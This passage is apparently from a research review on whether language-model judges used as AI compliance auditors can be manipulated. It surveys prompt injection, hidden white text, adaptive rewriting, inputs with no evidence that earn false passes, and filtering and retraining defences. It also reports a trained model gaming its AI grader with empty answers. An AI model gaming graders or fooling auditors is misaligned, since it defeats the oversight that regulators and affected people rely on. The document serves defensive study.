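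A regulator could respond by spelling out its criteria in more detail. However, *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying a rubric without human labels made AI judges agree more with each other but not with people. An auditee could also use a more detailed list of what counts as compliance to work out what to write. *PReMISE* (2026) describes a way to measure this risk. An attacker reads the rubric and tries to get a good score, and a separate verifier checks the result. Running this test on several versions of the same requirement, from broad to narrow, could show how the level of detail affects manipulation much better than comparing two different standards.

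### Verdicts that survive without the rule

If a judge gives the same verdict whatever rule it receives, then the verdict depends on the file, which the auditee wrote. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, tested for this by changing the rule and leaving the case alone. They deleted the rule, swapped it for one from another field of regulation, or negated it by turning "must" into "must not". For a case $d$, a rule $R$ and its altered version $R_\tau$, their sensitivity score is

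$$\mathrm{OCS}_\tau = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } V(d,R) \neq V(d,R_\tau)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

averaged over many cases. They ran five open-weight models on up to 200 cases in each of 20 fields, including data protection, finance and AI safety.

Deletion changed only 5.3% of verdicts, negation 7.0% and swapping 8.2%. The four general-purpose models were right 90% to 92% of the time with the rule in place, and their accuracy stayed within four points of that without it. The fifth model, a safety filter called Llama Guard that the researchers adapted to the task, answered "compliant" almost every time and was right in 51% of cases.

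An innocent explanation is that the models may not need the prompt to quote the law. A story about a company that sells medical records without consent describes a violation either way, and a model may know the law from its training. To check this, Sadhu and colleagues selected the cases where deleting the rule had turned a right answer into a wrong one, between 94 and 187 for each general-purpose model. In these cases, swapping the rule changed the verdict 73% to 100% of the time. So the models can use a rule when the answer depends on it, although a high figure was likely because the verdict had already changed once in each of these cases.

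The prompt also cut each rule off after 300 characters, so it may have omitted the decisive clause in some cases. On a set of contract questions, where the text to apply was short and closely tied to the document, Llama-3.3-70B changed 32% of its verdicts, compared with 8% on the main set. *Verdict Without the Rule* is therefore weaker evidence that models ignore rules than the headline suggests. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) avoids part of this problem in a test on medical conversations by reversing the criterion, so that the correct verdict must reverse too. The judge changed its verdict in only 16.8% of pairs in one set and 32.2% in another.

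Sadhu and colleagues tried to fix low sensitivity by making the model quote the relevant clause before answering. No model improved significantly, and one got 2.8 points worse on the cases the change was meant to help. The sensitivity test could still be a useful routine check on an auditor, since it needs no expert labels and only a few extra runs for each requirement. Halden's regulator could rerun the oversight question without the text of Article 14, and then with a record-keeping rule in its place.

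The check would catch an auditor that passes everything, or a software fault that stops the criteria from reaching the model, such as a prompt that silently cuts them off at 300 characters. It would probably also catch an auditor that responds to a document's general tone, if its verdict on oversight stayed the same after someone replaced the oversight rule with an unrelated one. A low score should prompt an investigation but doesn't prove a fault, since a blatant violation may fail under almost any rule.

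A sensitivity test that changes the rule would not catch the weakness that Sarkar found. A judge that gives credit for a phrase inserted to match the criteria is still responding to the rule, so it could get an excellent sensitivity score. A regulator would need a second test that keeps the rule fixed and adds empty assertions to the file.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, ran a more demanding test on newer models. The judges had to notice when an answer cited an internet standard that a later one had replaced. Each faulty answer was paired with a correct one that cited the same standard at a date when it was still in force, so a judge that objected to everything old would wrongly reject the correct answer. The judges always saw summaries of both standards. In some runs they also received an official-looking register of replacements from which the researchers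 had removed half the entries.

With the summaries alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 faults whose entries were missing from the register, but with the register added it caught only 1. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9, and the smaller Gemma 4 from 13 to none. Catches also fell when the register contained only the true statement that no replacement was recorded. If Halden gave its auditor an incident register that left out the embarrassing entries, the auditor might overlook the same incidents in the accompanying documents. Labelling the register as an unverified note restored most of the lost catches for the three larger models, but it also brought back false alarms. This precaution is easy to apply to anything the auditee supplies, and it is better tested than harsh prompting.

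### Rewriting until the score rises

The experiments so far give the attacker one attempt. A firm with its own copy of the auditor can read the verdict, edit the file and try again. Nobody seems to have measured this on compliance files, but *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) measured it on 984 papers submitted to computational linguistics conferences. Qwen3.6-35B reviewed each paper, gave it an overall score and then edited it in response to the review. The cycle ran ten times.

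The editing instructions came in three versions. The constrained version allowed only superficial changes, such as clearer wording. The default version neither forbade nor encouraged deeper changes. The adversarial version allowed anything that might get the paper accepted, including invented results. As a baseline, the researchers had the model review the unedited papers ten times. The table compares the final scores with the starting scores.

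| Condition | Score rose | Unchanged | Score fell | Rose, rejected papers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 27.1% | 44.7% | 28.2% | 25.6% |
| Constrained | 36.0% | 41.7% | 22.4% | 42.4% |
| Default | 30.6% | 44.1% | 25.3% | 28.1% |
| Adversarial | 35.6% | 35.9% | 28.5% | 39.6% |

The paper's abstract reports that gaming raised the scores of 36% of papers, but the top row shows that 27% rose with no edits at all, because the reviewer's scores are unstable. The difference is about nine percentage points for all papers and 17 for those the conference had rejected after human review. Constrained editing produced a statistically clear but small average improvement of 0.20 standard deviations (0.32 for rejected papers). At the researchers' strict threshold, default editing had no significant effect, and adversarial editing had a significant effect only on rejected papers.

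It's surprising that permission to cheat didn't help more. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that new methodological claims may have clashed with the rest of the paper, and that the model's safety training may have kept it from inventing much. Nearly all of the model's adversarial edits expanded the description of methods, and it rarely used the options for fabricated evidence. So the experiment probably understates what a person willing to lie could achieve. But it also gave the attacker an advantage, access to the reviewer's exact model and prompt. Hatzel and colleagues did not test whether the gains carry over to a different reviewer.

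The comparison of first and last scores also leaves out the option of keeping the best of the ten versions. That option helps when scores are this noisy, unless a rule limits resubmission (a later section covers such limits).

It is hard to say whether the constrained edits were gaming. Some only polished the paper, while others reorganised it substantially and may have improved it. Hatzel and colleagues say the answer depends on how far one trusts human reviewers to look past surface improvements, and they had no human reviews of the edited papers.

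The line between clarification and manipulation is somewhat easier to draw for compliance, because a verdict can be checked against what the firm actually does. Halden's reviewers approve each refusal in four seconds, however well the documentation reads. If a rewrite turns Halden's fail into a pass, the pass is false, even if every edit was meant only to clarify. If a compliant firm rewrites a confusing file and its false fail disappears, the audit has become more accurate. The kind of edit matters less than whether the verdict moves towards the truth. A ban on polishing would therefore be a mistake, and a filter for suspicious text (the subject of the next section) would not flag the edits that worked best here. This test doesn't help with the credit-scoring file that experts scored 1, 5 and 5, because nobody can say which verdict is correct.

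### Synthetic files, single readings and small samples

Language models wrote the files in AIReg-Bench and in Sarkar's test. Marino and colleagues used model-written files because hardly any real AI Act documentation is public. Real files are longer and contain tables, old versions and contradictions between departments. That could make manipulation harder, because a false claim is more likely to contradict something else in the file, or easier, because there is more material in which to hide an awkward fact. Model-written violations may also be more obvious than real ones. In early drafts for AIReg-Bench, the violations were so blatant that the researchers had to rework their prompts.

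In both tests the judge read a short text once and answered, whereas the compliance professionals whom Marino and colleagues interviewed described a long exchange between lawyers, engineers and regulators. An auditor that can ask Halden how long an average review takes might expose an evasive description. But each reply also gives Halden another chance to persuade the auditor, and the only evidence on persistence with a compliance tool is the single ChatGPT conversation in which a user's objection changed the verdict. An experiment on this would need an auditee that argues back, and would have to count both the faults the auditor finds by asking questions and the correct fail verdicts it abandons.

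The sample sizes are easier to fix. Measuring a false-pass rate of around 73% to within five percentage points requires roughly 300 manipulated files, and Sarkar had about 15 for the Consumer Duty. AIReg-Bench would be a good starting point because its files come with expert scores. Researchers could take the excerpts that all three experts considered non-compliant, write several versions of each without changing the facts, and have experts confirm that the correct verdict is still the same. That would give false-pass rates for the original and manipulated versions of the same cases.

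## Experiments on filtering and separating what the auditor reads

An auditor can try to catch or neutralise manipulative text before it affects the verdict. Detectors flag a suspicious file or passage. Other defences change how the file reaches the model that judges it, or train that model to ignore instructions inside the file. Almost none of the experiments on these defences used compliance files. The evidence comes from tests on AI judges that grade translations and chatbot answers, and on AI agents that read emails or call software tools.

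### Detecting suspicious text

A perplexity filter looks for text that a language model predicts badly. For a text $x$ of $n$ tokens, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to pick from 20 equally likely tokens. Ordinary prose scores low. Strings that a search program has assembled to push a judge towards a verdict often look like gibberish and score high.

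The filter compares a score $M$, here the perplexity, with a threshold $\tau$:

$$G(x) = \begin{cases}\text{accept} & \text{if } M(x) \le \tau\\ \text{flag} & \text{if } M(x) > \tau\end{cases}$$

A sensible way to set the threshold $\tau$ is to run the filter on honest files and choose a value that few of them exceed. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more honest files.

Averaging over a long file hides short insertions. Suppose Halden's eighty pages come to 40,000 tokens with a perplexity of 20, and 40 of those tokens are gibberish with a perplexity of 5,000. The perplexity of the whole file is then 20.1. The windowed version cuts the file into short stretches $w_1,\dots,w_k$ and uses the worst one:

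$$M(x) = \max_{j}\ \mathrm{PPL}(w_j)$$

A window of 100 tokens that contains all the gibberish has a perplexity of about 180, which is easy to spot. But the filter has to check 400 windows per file. If each window in an honest file had an independent 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, the filter would flag about a third of honest files. Technical documentation also contains many tables, log codes and abbreviations that a language model predicts badly, so honest windows can have high perplexity too.

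A planted instruction in fluent English has normal perplexity, so a detector has to respond to meaning to catch it. The simplest such detector is a second language model that reads the file and reports whether it contains an attempt at manipulation. Developers have also trained dedicated classifiers, and *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing injection defences, includes four such detectors, among them Meta's PromptGuard. A model-based detector also has to read the hostile text, so an attacker may be able to mislead both it and the judge.

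In *CourtGuard*, Wu and Maslowski (2025) tried to reduce false alarms by having one model argue that a text is harmless, another argue that it is an injection, and a third read both arguments and decide. They compared this with a single model that decides alone, using three models small enough to run on a local computer. The attacks were 5,000 emails from a public injection contest, and the harmless texts were 330 prompts that contain words typical of injections.

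| Model | Attacks caught, single model | Attacks caught, courtroom | Harmless texts accepted, single model | Harmless texts accepted, courtroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12b | 95.7% | 73.8% | 58.5% | 73.6% |
| Llama-3.3-8B | 59.8% | 14.9% | 90.6% | 94.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 17.4% | 25.6% | 99.1% | 99.1% |

On average, the courtroom accepted 6 percentage points more of the harmless texts than the single model did, but caught 20 points fewer of the attacks. On another dataset, it caught fewer attacks with all three models. Wu and Maslowski conclude that the single model is the better detector overall. The choice of model mattered more than the arrangement, since even at its best Phi-4-mini let three quarters of the emailed attacks through.

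False alarms are still a serious problem for auditors. Compliance documents contain many instructions that a detector could mistake for attacks, such as a manual telling Halden's reviewers to disregard the model's score when an applicant has new income. The single Gemma detector, the only one that caught nearly all the attacks, flagged 42% of harmless texts that contained suspicious words.

### Changing how the file reaches the judge

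The obvious remedy for hidden text, like the instructions in the 2025 preprints, is to give the judge only what a person would see. Software renders each page as an image, reads the visible characters from it, and passes only those to the judge. This should remove white text on a white page.

*Too Easily Fooled?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on PDFs that each contained a very easy question, such as 1+2, and an instruction to give a particular answer, written in hidden white text or visible black text. GPT-4o, reading the PDF directly, followed the white text, while DeepSeek-V3 mostly ignored it. When the models were shown screenshots of two of the files instead, none could see the white text. This was a very small check, and text that is faint rather than invisible might survive the conversion. The black text misled most of the models, including some that had ignored the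 white text.

Conversion therefore forces the attacker to put an injection where a human reader might notice it, but doesn't stop the injection. An auditor could also compare the text stored in the file with the text visible on the page, and flag any sentence that appears only in the file. This check would flag some honest files, such as those with image descriptions for blind readers, but a person could clear those quickly.

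A similar clean-up works on text disguised by odd encoding or formatting. Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), sorts the successful attacks from a 2024 hacking competition into four classes. Converting the input to a standard form neutralises three of them. The fourth, which presents the attacker's request as part of a legitimate task, still works because it depends on meaning rather than form.

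Re-tokenisation splits words into smaller pieces than the model normally uses. An optimised attack string often depends on an exact sequence of tokens, so splitting it differently can stop it from working. Ideally, the judge can still read ordinary prose split this way.

The easiest defences to apply only change the prompt. Delimiters mark the start and end of the auditee's material, so that the judge can treat everything between them as evidence. Sandwich prevention repeats the instructions after the material, so that the judge reads the real task last. A warning tells the judge to ignore instructions in the material. In Guo and colleagues' test, a warning was enough for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to answer all the single-question files correctly, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still followed visible instructions on the true-or-false question. The warning also said that the PDF might push the model towards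 wrong answers, which is more specific than an auditor's warning could usually be.

Training can make a model respect the boundary more reliably. *StruQ* (2024) describes a system that reserves special tokens as delimiters and deletes any copies of them from the submitted data, so nobody can fake the boundary. The developers then train the model on some examples where the only instruction is in the trusted part of the input, and others where the data also contains an instruction but the correct answer responds only to the trusted one.

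A successor, SecAlign, also trains on clean and contaminated examples. According to *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), it uses direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour the better of two answers to the same input, in this case the one that ignores the planted instruction. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports that known hand-written attacks against StruQ models succeed close to 0% of the time. In a compliance audit, such a model should ignore an order to pass Halden, but it would still take in Halden's false claims.

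### Results on model judges

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest comparison of these defences on judges. Its test system, RobustJudge, runs 15 attacks and 8 defences on 13 models. The defence results are for translations. The researchers generated deliberately poor answers, checked the defects by hand, and measured how often an attack raised the judge's score, after correcting for any real change in quality.

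| Defence | Attacks that still succeed | Honest use preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 27.7% | 43.3% |
| Windowed perplexity filter | 21.7% | 40.0% |
| Model-based detector | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Re-tokenisation | 16.8% | 29.7% |
| Delimiters | 61.1% | 93.4% |
| Instructions repeated after the material | 63.8% | 92.2% |
| Warning | 61.8% | 93.0% |
| StruQ's formatting without its training | 59.8% | 84.1% |

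The last column shows the share of honest inputs accepted for the three detectors, and how well the judge's scores on honest inputs stay the same for the other defences. Without any defence, about 60% of the attacks succeeded (66% in the comparison for StruQ), so delimiters, repeated instructions and warnings had no measurable effect. The StruQ row is a weak test of StruQ because the researchers did not change the judge's parameters, and so omitted the training that teaches the model to respect the boundary.

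The defences that did block attacks also disrupted honest use. The ordinary perplexity filter rejected 57% of honest inputs, and re-tokenisation changed honest scores so much that an auditor using it could hardly trust any verdict. Li and colleagues average the share of attacks that succeed and the share of honest use that is lost, and the model-based detector has the lowest average, at 30.3%. None of the eight defences beats having no defence on this measure, since an undefended judge would score 29.9% by losing no honest use and letting through 59.7% of attacks. Equal weights probably don't suit an audit, where a false alarm might take a few minutes of reading to check and a false pass could affect thousands of loan applicants.

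These attack success rates also count small changes, such as a score rising from 3 to 4, even if the pass mark is 7. This matters most for GPT-5. Across seven attacks, the scores GPT-5 gave rose in 83% of cases, but the average rise was equivalent to only about 1.2 points out of ten. For gpt-oss-120B, which judged the financial promotions in the previous section, the figures were 92% and 2.6 points. These two models, both from August 2025, were the newest judges tested. Li and colleagues found no consistent advantage for models with stronger reasoning.

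The judge's prompt had a large effect. Under one attack, Mistral-7B failed to prefer the good translation 37.5% of the time with one standard prompt and 96.3% with another. The researchers then searched for a better prompt, component by component, and reduced the failure rate to 14.2%. But OpenChat-3.5 did worse with their prompt, failing 6.1% of the time on average, compared with 2.1% for an existing prompt. Whoever runs an auditor should test the exact prompt and model they plan to use.

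Maloyan's experiments more closely simulate a determined auditee, because the attack adapts to the judge's replies. A program produces many variants of a manipulative text, keeps those that move the judge most while staying close to the original, recombines them and tries again, with up to 1,000 queries per attack. An attack succeeds if it moves the judge's score by at least two points or reverses the judge's choice between two answers. In 200 tests per judge, the attack succeeded 73.8% of the time on Gemma-3-4B, 72.3% on Gemma-3-27B, 58.2% on Llama-3.2-3B, 45.7% on GPT-4 and 42.9% on Claude 3 Opus. A plain injected command worked on GPT-4 32.4% of the time, so the search added about 13 percentage points.

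The thesis also reports the attack's success rate with a defence in place. The natural baseline is the 73.8% success rate against Gemma-3-4B, the most vulnerable undefended judge.

| Defence | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|
| Perplexity check | 58.4% |
| Instruction filter | 63.7% |
| Content moderation | 67.5% |
| All three combined | 42.1% |

Each figure has a margin of error of nearly seven points, so the small effect of content moderation could easily be chance. The combined result is close to the 46% or so that would remain if the filters caught attacks independently of one another. That is some reason to combine filters, but their false alarms also add up, and the comparison lists no false-alarm rates. Panels of different models, covered in the next section, did better.

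None of these judges is close to the current frontier. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and Claude 3 Opus from 2024, and the other three models in the thesis have 27 billion parameters or fewer. Maloyan also adapted the defence figures from an earlier paper. The exact percentages probably don't apply to a strong judge in late 2026. GPT-5's results suggest that better models' scores may shift less under attack, though the models are not immune.

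### What to do with a flag

Most audited firms will probably not plant manipulative content in their files, so a detector's flag is limited evidence of manipulation. Suppose an auditor receives 1,000 files, 20 of them manipulated, and its detector catches 80% of the manipulated files and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. The detector would flag 65 files, of which only 16 would be manipulated.

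| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Honest | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 flagged files, about a quarter, are manipulated. In general, if a share $b$ of files is manipulated, the detector catches a share $r$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, then

$$P(\text{manipulated} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

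If 200 of the 1,000 files were manipulated, 80% of the same detector's flags would be correct. If 20 were manipulated but the detector wrongly flagged 57% of honest files, as Li and colleagues' perplexity filter did on translations, less than 3% of its flags would be correct.

An automatic fail would therefore be a bad response to a flag. In the example, it would punish 49 honest firms to catch 16 others. It would also let a competitor or an angry customer make Halden fail by getting a suspicious sentence into its file. And a nervous firm with good oversight might plant an instruction too, so manipulation doesn't prove non-compliance.

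Silently deleting the flagged passage is safer, but it can remove real evidence. If the detector flags the manual for Halden's reviewers, the judge may wrongly conclude that Halden has no manual.

It seems better to send the flagged passage to a person and run the judge with and without it. If the verdict on a requirement changes, the person should check the underlying facts, for example by opening the review logs. If the passage contains an obvious instruction to the judge, the regulator can penalise the attempt itself, as ICML did with hidden prompts. The workload is manageable, since 65 flags at ten minutes each take about eleven hours, while a single conventional AI Act assessment can take two and a half days.

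The auditor should also avoid immediately telling a firm which passage triggered the detector, because the firm can then reword it and resubmit. A firm flagged by mistake needs some explanation to defend itself, so the human reviewer could provide the details after the case is closed to new documents.

The four missed files are harder to deal with. An unflagged file in this example has only a 0.4% chance of being manipulated, but that is mostly because only 2% of files were manipulated to begin with. The regulator's random re-examination of passes should include unflagged files, or nobody will find out how many the detector misses.

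### Fluent text with nothing to flag

Compliance theatre passes these filters because it contains almost nothing they look for. Several polished pages about Halden's commitment to human oversight contain no instructions to the judge, hidden text or strange strings. The pages probably also have lower perplexity than the honest log tables, especially if a language model wrote the pages. An injection detector would find very little to flag in the compliant-sounding phrases that misled the judge of financial promotions.

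Maloyan similarly distinguishes attacks that inject a command from attacks that shift the verdict through content or context. Filters can recognise injected commands by their markers, but catching the other attacks requires checking whether several different judges agree. Even agreement doesn't prove the verdict is right, since every judge on a panel may accept a claim in Halden's file that reviewers spend four minutes on each refusal, even if it is false.

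A detector for empty compliance language could show an auditor where to ask questions. If a passage on oversight contains no names, times or figures, the auditor could ask for them and check the answers against the logs. The detector alone often couldn't show whether a vague passage describes a real procedure, because the evidence for that may be outside the file.

### Attackers who adjust to the defence

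Most results on filters so far come from tests against attackers who didn't know the filters were there. Wu and Maslowski tested only fixed attacks, and Li and colleagues leave testing against attackers who know the defence to future work. Li and colleagues did find a hint that standard attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is. These attacks barely changed the scores given by a commercial judging service from Alibaba Cloud, but when they combined an automated search with irrelevant padding, the overall score of one flawed answer varied between about 4 and 8 out of 10.

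In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden output). The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. In the new tests, attackers repeatedly revised their text based on how the defended model responded. Some attackers were programs and others were people, including more than 500 contest participants. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

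Two of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested were delimiter marking and repeated instructions. Fixed attacks on AI agents had success rates as low as 1% against these defences, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The contest participants also found 265 successful attacks on one and 178 on the other. The twelve also included StruQ and a version of SecAlign, and Nasr and colleagues conclude that none of the defences they tested is robust.

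Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence can be broken, not how much computing that takes. A firm that runs its own copy of the auditor is in roughly that position, since it can query the copy for hours. A firm that gets one submission to a regulator's private auditor would have to develop its text on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the auditor. In Maloyan's experiments, between 50.5% and 62.6% of attacks transferred from one open model to another, so keeping the auditor private helps somewhat but not enough.

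An auditor might not notice that firms had adapted. If firms learn to avoid the detector in the earlier example, so that it catches 10% of manipulated files instead of 80%, the number of flags falls only from 65 to 51, because most of the flags were false alarms. A regulator watching the total might take this modest drop as good news. It would have to keep testing the detector with new manipulated files of its own to see how far the detection rate had fallen.

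Defenders have since started to include adaptive attackers in their own tests. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the strongest fixed attack with the strongest adaptive one for each of several defences on Qwen3-4B, a small model. Average attack success rises from 21.7% to 41.8%, still far below the rates in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The paper proposes training the model to reason about whether following a passage would serve the user's task. This is promising for an email assistant but less useful for an auditor, because a passage arguing that Halden complies is directly relevant to the auditor's task.

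Another proposal, *MINE* (2026), removes passages that a relevance filter flags as suspicious. Its developers tested it on question answering with Llama-3.1-70B, using an attack they designed with full knowledge of the method. Among the rival defences, two kinds of warning let through 61% and 80% of the attacks, and more than 97% when the documents were longer. Repeating the instructions let through 16%, rising to 40% with the longer documents. *MINE* reports better accuracy under this attack than any of the rival defences, though an attack designed by someone else would be a more convincing test. The effect of length is a problem for AI auditors, which will often read files of eighty pages or more.

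Attacks that people wrote for other models now work much less often on frontier models. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from a public contest succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The researchers then had teams of AI agents search for injections together, sharing notes and their best attempts, and found that even the most robust models they tested followed planted instructions. Resistance fell as the attacking models became more capable. The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had very low resistance, which should worry firms and regulators that want to run an auditor on their own computers to keep files confidential.

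In that experiment, Kurakin and colleagues gave the attacker harmless goals, such as an unrelated call to a software tool, because a model may refuse a dangerous action even after an injection has fooled it. This makes the experiment more relevant to auditing than most agent tests, since a "compliant" verdict also looks harmless. An auditor that resists injected requests to steal passwords might still follow an injected request for a pass, so a supplier's general security scores could overstate how safe its auditor is.

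Checks outside the model have held up better, at least for the narrower problem of stopping models from leaking secrets. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from models across nine defence set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all leaked every secret under their default safety settings. When ordinary program code inspected each answer before release, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks.

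An auditor can't copy this success directly. Code can recognise a known password in an answer, but "compliant" is a legitimate answer, and the word alone doesn't show whether Halden earned it. Code can still check parts of the reasoning, such as whether a quoted sentence appears in the file or whether the average review time in the verdict matches the one calculated from the logs. If the logs are genuine, the second check would catch Halden's four-second average however well the documentation reads.

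*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) makes a related argument about detectors in general. A detector that scores 10% better on a fixed test is usually not measurably harder to evade. Defences that survive tend to rely on something the attacker cannot easily change, such as where the text came from or whether different models disagree about it. Halden, for example, can rewrite a paragraph as often as it likes but would find it much harder to forge a log that its bank customers also hold.

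## Experiments on retraining the auditor and on using several models

Filters are meant to keep manipulative text from reaching the judge. A developer can also retrain the judge so that such text has less effect on it, or a regulator can use a panel of several judges and combine their verdicts. None of the experiments on retraining or panels used compliance files. The retraining experiments tested judges that mark answers to maths and general-knowledge questions, and the panel experiments mostly tested judges that score chatbot answers.

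### Adding manipulated examples to the training data

To retrain a judge, developers take a set of cases with correct verdicts, add manipulated cases, and label each of those with the verdict it deserves. If Halden had padded its file to hide the four-second reviews, the padded file would go in as "not compliant". Training then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(M,V)\,\in\,D\,\cup\,D'} \log P_\theta(V \mid M, K, I)$$

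where $D$ holds the ordinary cases, $D'$ holds the manipulated ones, and $V$ is the correct verdict on material $M$. The loss is high when the model gives correct verdicts a low probability. Models trained to separate instructions from data, covered in the previous section, learn to ignore planted commands, whereas this training teaches the judge which verdict to give.

Ideally, the judge would train on the worst file that an attacker could submit about each case. In slightly different notation, Maloyan writes this goal as

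$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x' \in A(x)} \ell_\theta(x', V)\right]$$

where $A(x)$ is again the set of files an attacker could submit and $\ell_\theta$ is the loss on one file. Nobody can search all of $A(x)$, so developers train on the manipulations they have found and hope the lesson carries over to the rest. Maloyan warns that a defence against one class of attack sometimes makes a model more vulnerable to others.

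Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the problem while training a model whose answers were marked by an AI judge. The model stopped solving the questions and produced only very short responses with no reasoning, which the judge marked as correct. The researchers then tested twelve judges with ten short inputs that contain no evidence. Each judge saw a question, the correct answer and one of these inputs in place of a response, so it should never have returned a pass. Across five sets of questions, the average false-pass rate was 80.6% for LLaMA3-70B, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, 14.6% for GPT-4o, 12.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 6.0% for o1.

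For the repair, Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 marked responses from earlier work. They added 20,000 responses that they had cut off after the first sentence, before any useful content, and labelled as wrong. The table shows three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Average false-pass rate | Worst false-pass rate | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Accuracy on harder answers |
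|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training as a judge | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% | 80.2% |
| Trained on the 160,000 responses | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% | 82.5% |
| Trained on all 180,000 | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% | 84.4% |

The retrained judge was about as accurate on ordinary answers as the version without the extra examples, so it hadn't simply learned to fail everything. But most of the improvement in the false-pass rate seems to have come from ordinary practice at judging, which took the average from 12.6% to 1.1% before anyone added a manipulated example. (The untrained model also used a different prompt, which may explain part of that drop.)

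A much simpler change sometimes worked too. When Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B only the response and the correct answer, without the question, its false-pass rate fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on one set of maths problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-domain questions. An auditor can't use this method because it has no correct answer to compare the file with.

The training data contained none of the ten test inputs, and some of those inputs, such as punctuation marks, look quite different from the English sentences that the researchers added. This is some evidence that the repair generalises, but the test is narrow because all ten inputs are responses with no content.

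### A wider search for inputs that fool the judge

In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) ran a much harder test of this kind of repair. They began the work at Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor with a commercial interest in the problem, and the NeurIPS conference has accepted the paper. Their program searches for short inputs that carry no evidence but turn a fail into a pass. In the harshest test, the input replaces the whole answer, and a case counts as a false pass if any input in a large pool works. By this measure, false-pass rates exceeded 90% in 22 of 24 pairings of a general-purpose judge with a question set.

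Zhao and colleagues' retrained judge did far better, with an average false-pass rate of 5.8% over the four sets of questions. However, the same model trained without the 20,000 extra examples had a rate of 6.2%. The extra examples apparently taught the judge to resist little beyond inputs similar to those examples.

Li, Wu and Liu then retrained several judges on 10,000 examples each. Half were correct answers in untidy formats, labelled as passes. The other half were failures: realistic wrong answers and inputs with no evidence, either alone or planted inside plausible solutions. The inputs used in training all came from searches on the judge's own model family (the Llama models, for example). They tested the retrained judges on these inputs and on inputs from searches on other families. They also compared plain sampling from the pool with sampling that gave equal weight to nine types of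 input.

| Judge | Retraining | False passes, familiar inputs | False passes, inputs from other families | Correct answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge (built on Llama 3) | None | 99.1% | 30.4% | 98.5% |
| | Plain | 0.0% | 32.3% | 100% |
| | Balanced | 0.2% | 10.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | None | 99.4% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| | Plain | 3.7% | 0.4% | 99.9% |
| | Balanced | 3.8% | 0.6% | 99.9% |

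Plain retraining fixed Qwen3-30B almost completely but did not help Omni-Judge on inputs from other families. On one set of questions, 99% of Omni-Judge's remaining failures came from a single type of input, of which the training pool contained at most two examples. Giving the rare types equal weight cut the failure rate to 10%. The judge had seen at least an example or two of each of the nine types, so these figures don't show how well it would handle a new type.

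*Auditing the Gatekeepers*, a vendor blog post by Unit 42 on the same work, claims that retraining can reduce attack success from about 99% to near zero. The paper supports this claim for Qwen3-30B, but for Omni-Judge it does so only on familiar inputs.

Some mixtures of training examples made Omni-Judge much worse on unfamiliar inputs. After training on the ten inputs that had fooled it most widely, its false-pass rate was 1.3% on familiar inputs and 98.2% on inputs from other families, compared with 30.4% before any retraining. After training on a mixture of 50 inputs, most of them from just two types, the rates were 0.7% and 99.9%. A supplier that tested only on familiar inputs would have judged both repairs successful.

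Training on five inputs, each from a different type, cut the false-pass rate on other families' inputs to 1.3%, but the judge then failed 16.5% of correct answers. Training on ten inputs spread over all nine types worked best, with 4.0% false passes and no loss of correct answers. Each result comes from a single training run, so luck may explain some of the differences.

Li, Wu and Liu also ran their search again on the retrained judges. None of the 50 candidates it found fooled Omni-Judge, and none of 807 fooled Qwen3-30B. When they searched on two other models and collected 3,954 new inputs, the balanced Omni-Judge had a false-pass rate of 12.3% on them. Searching for new attacks is a better test than using a fixed list, but the search program was the same one that had produced the training data. The attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second*, discussed in the previous section, were free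 to try other methods.

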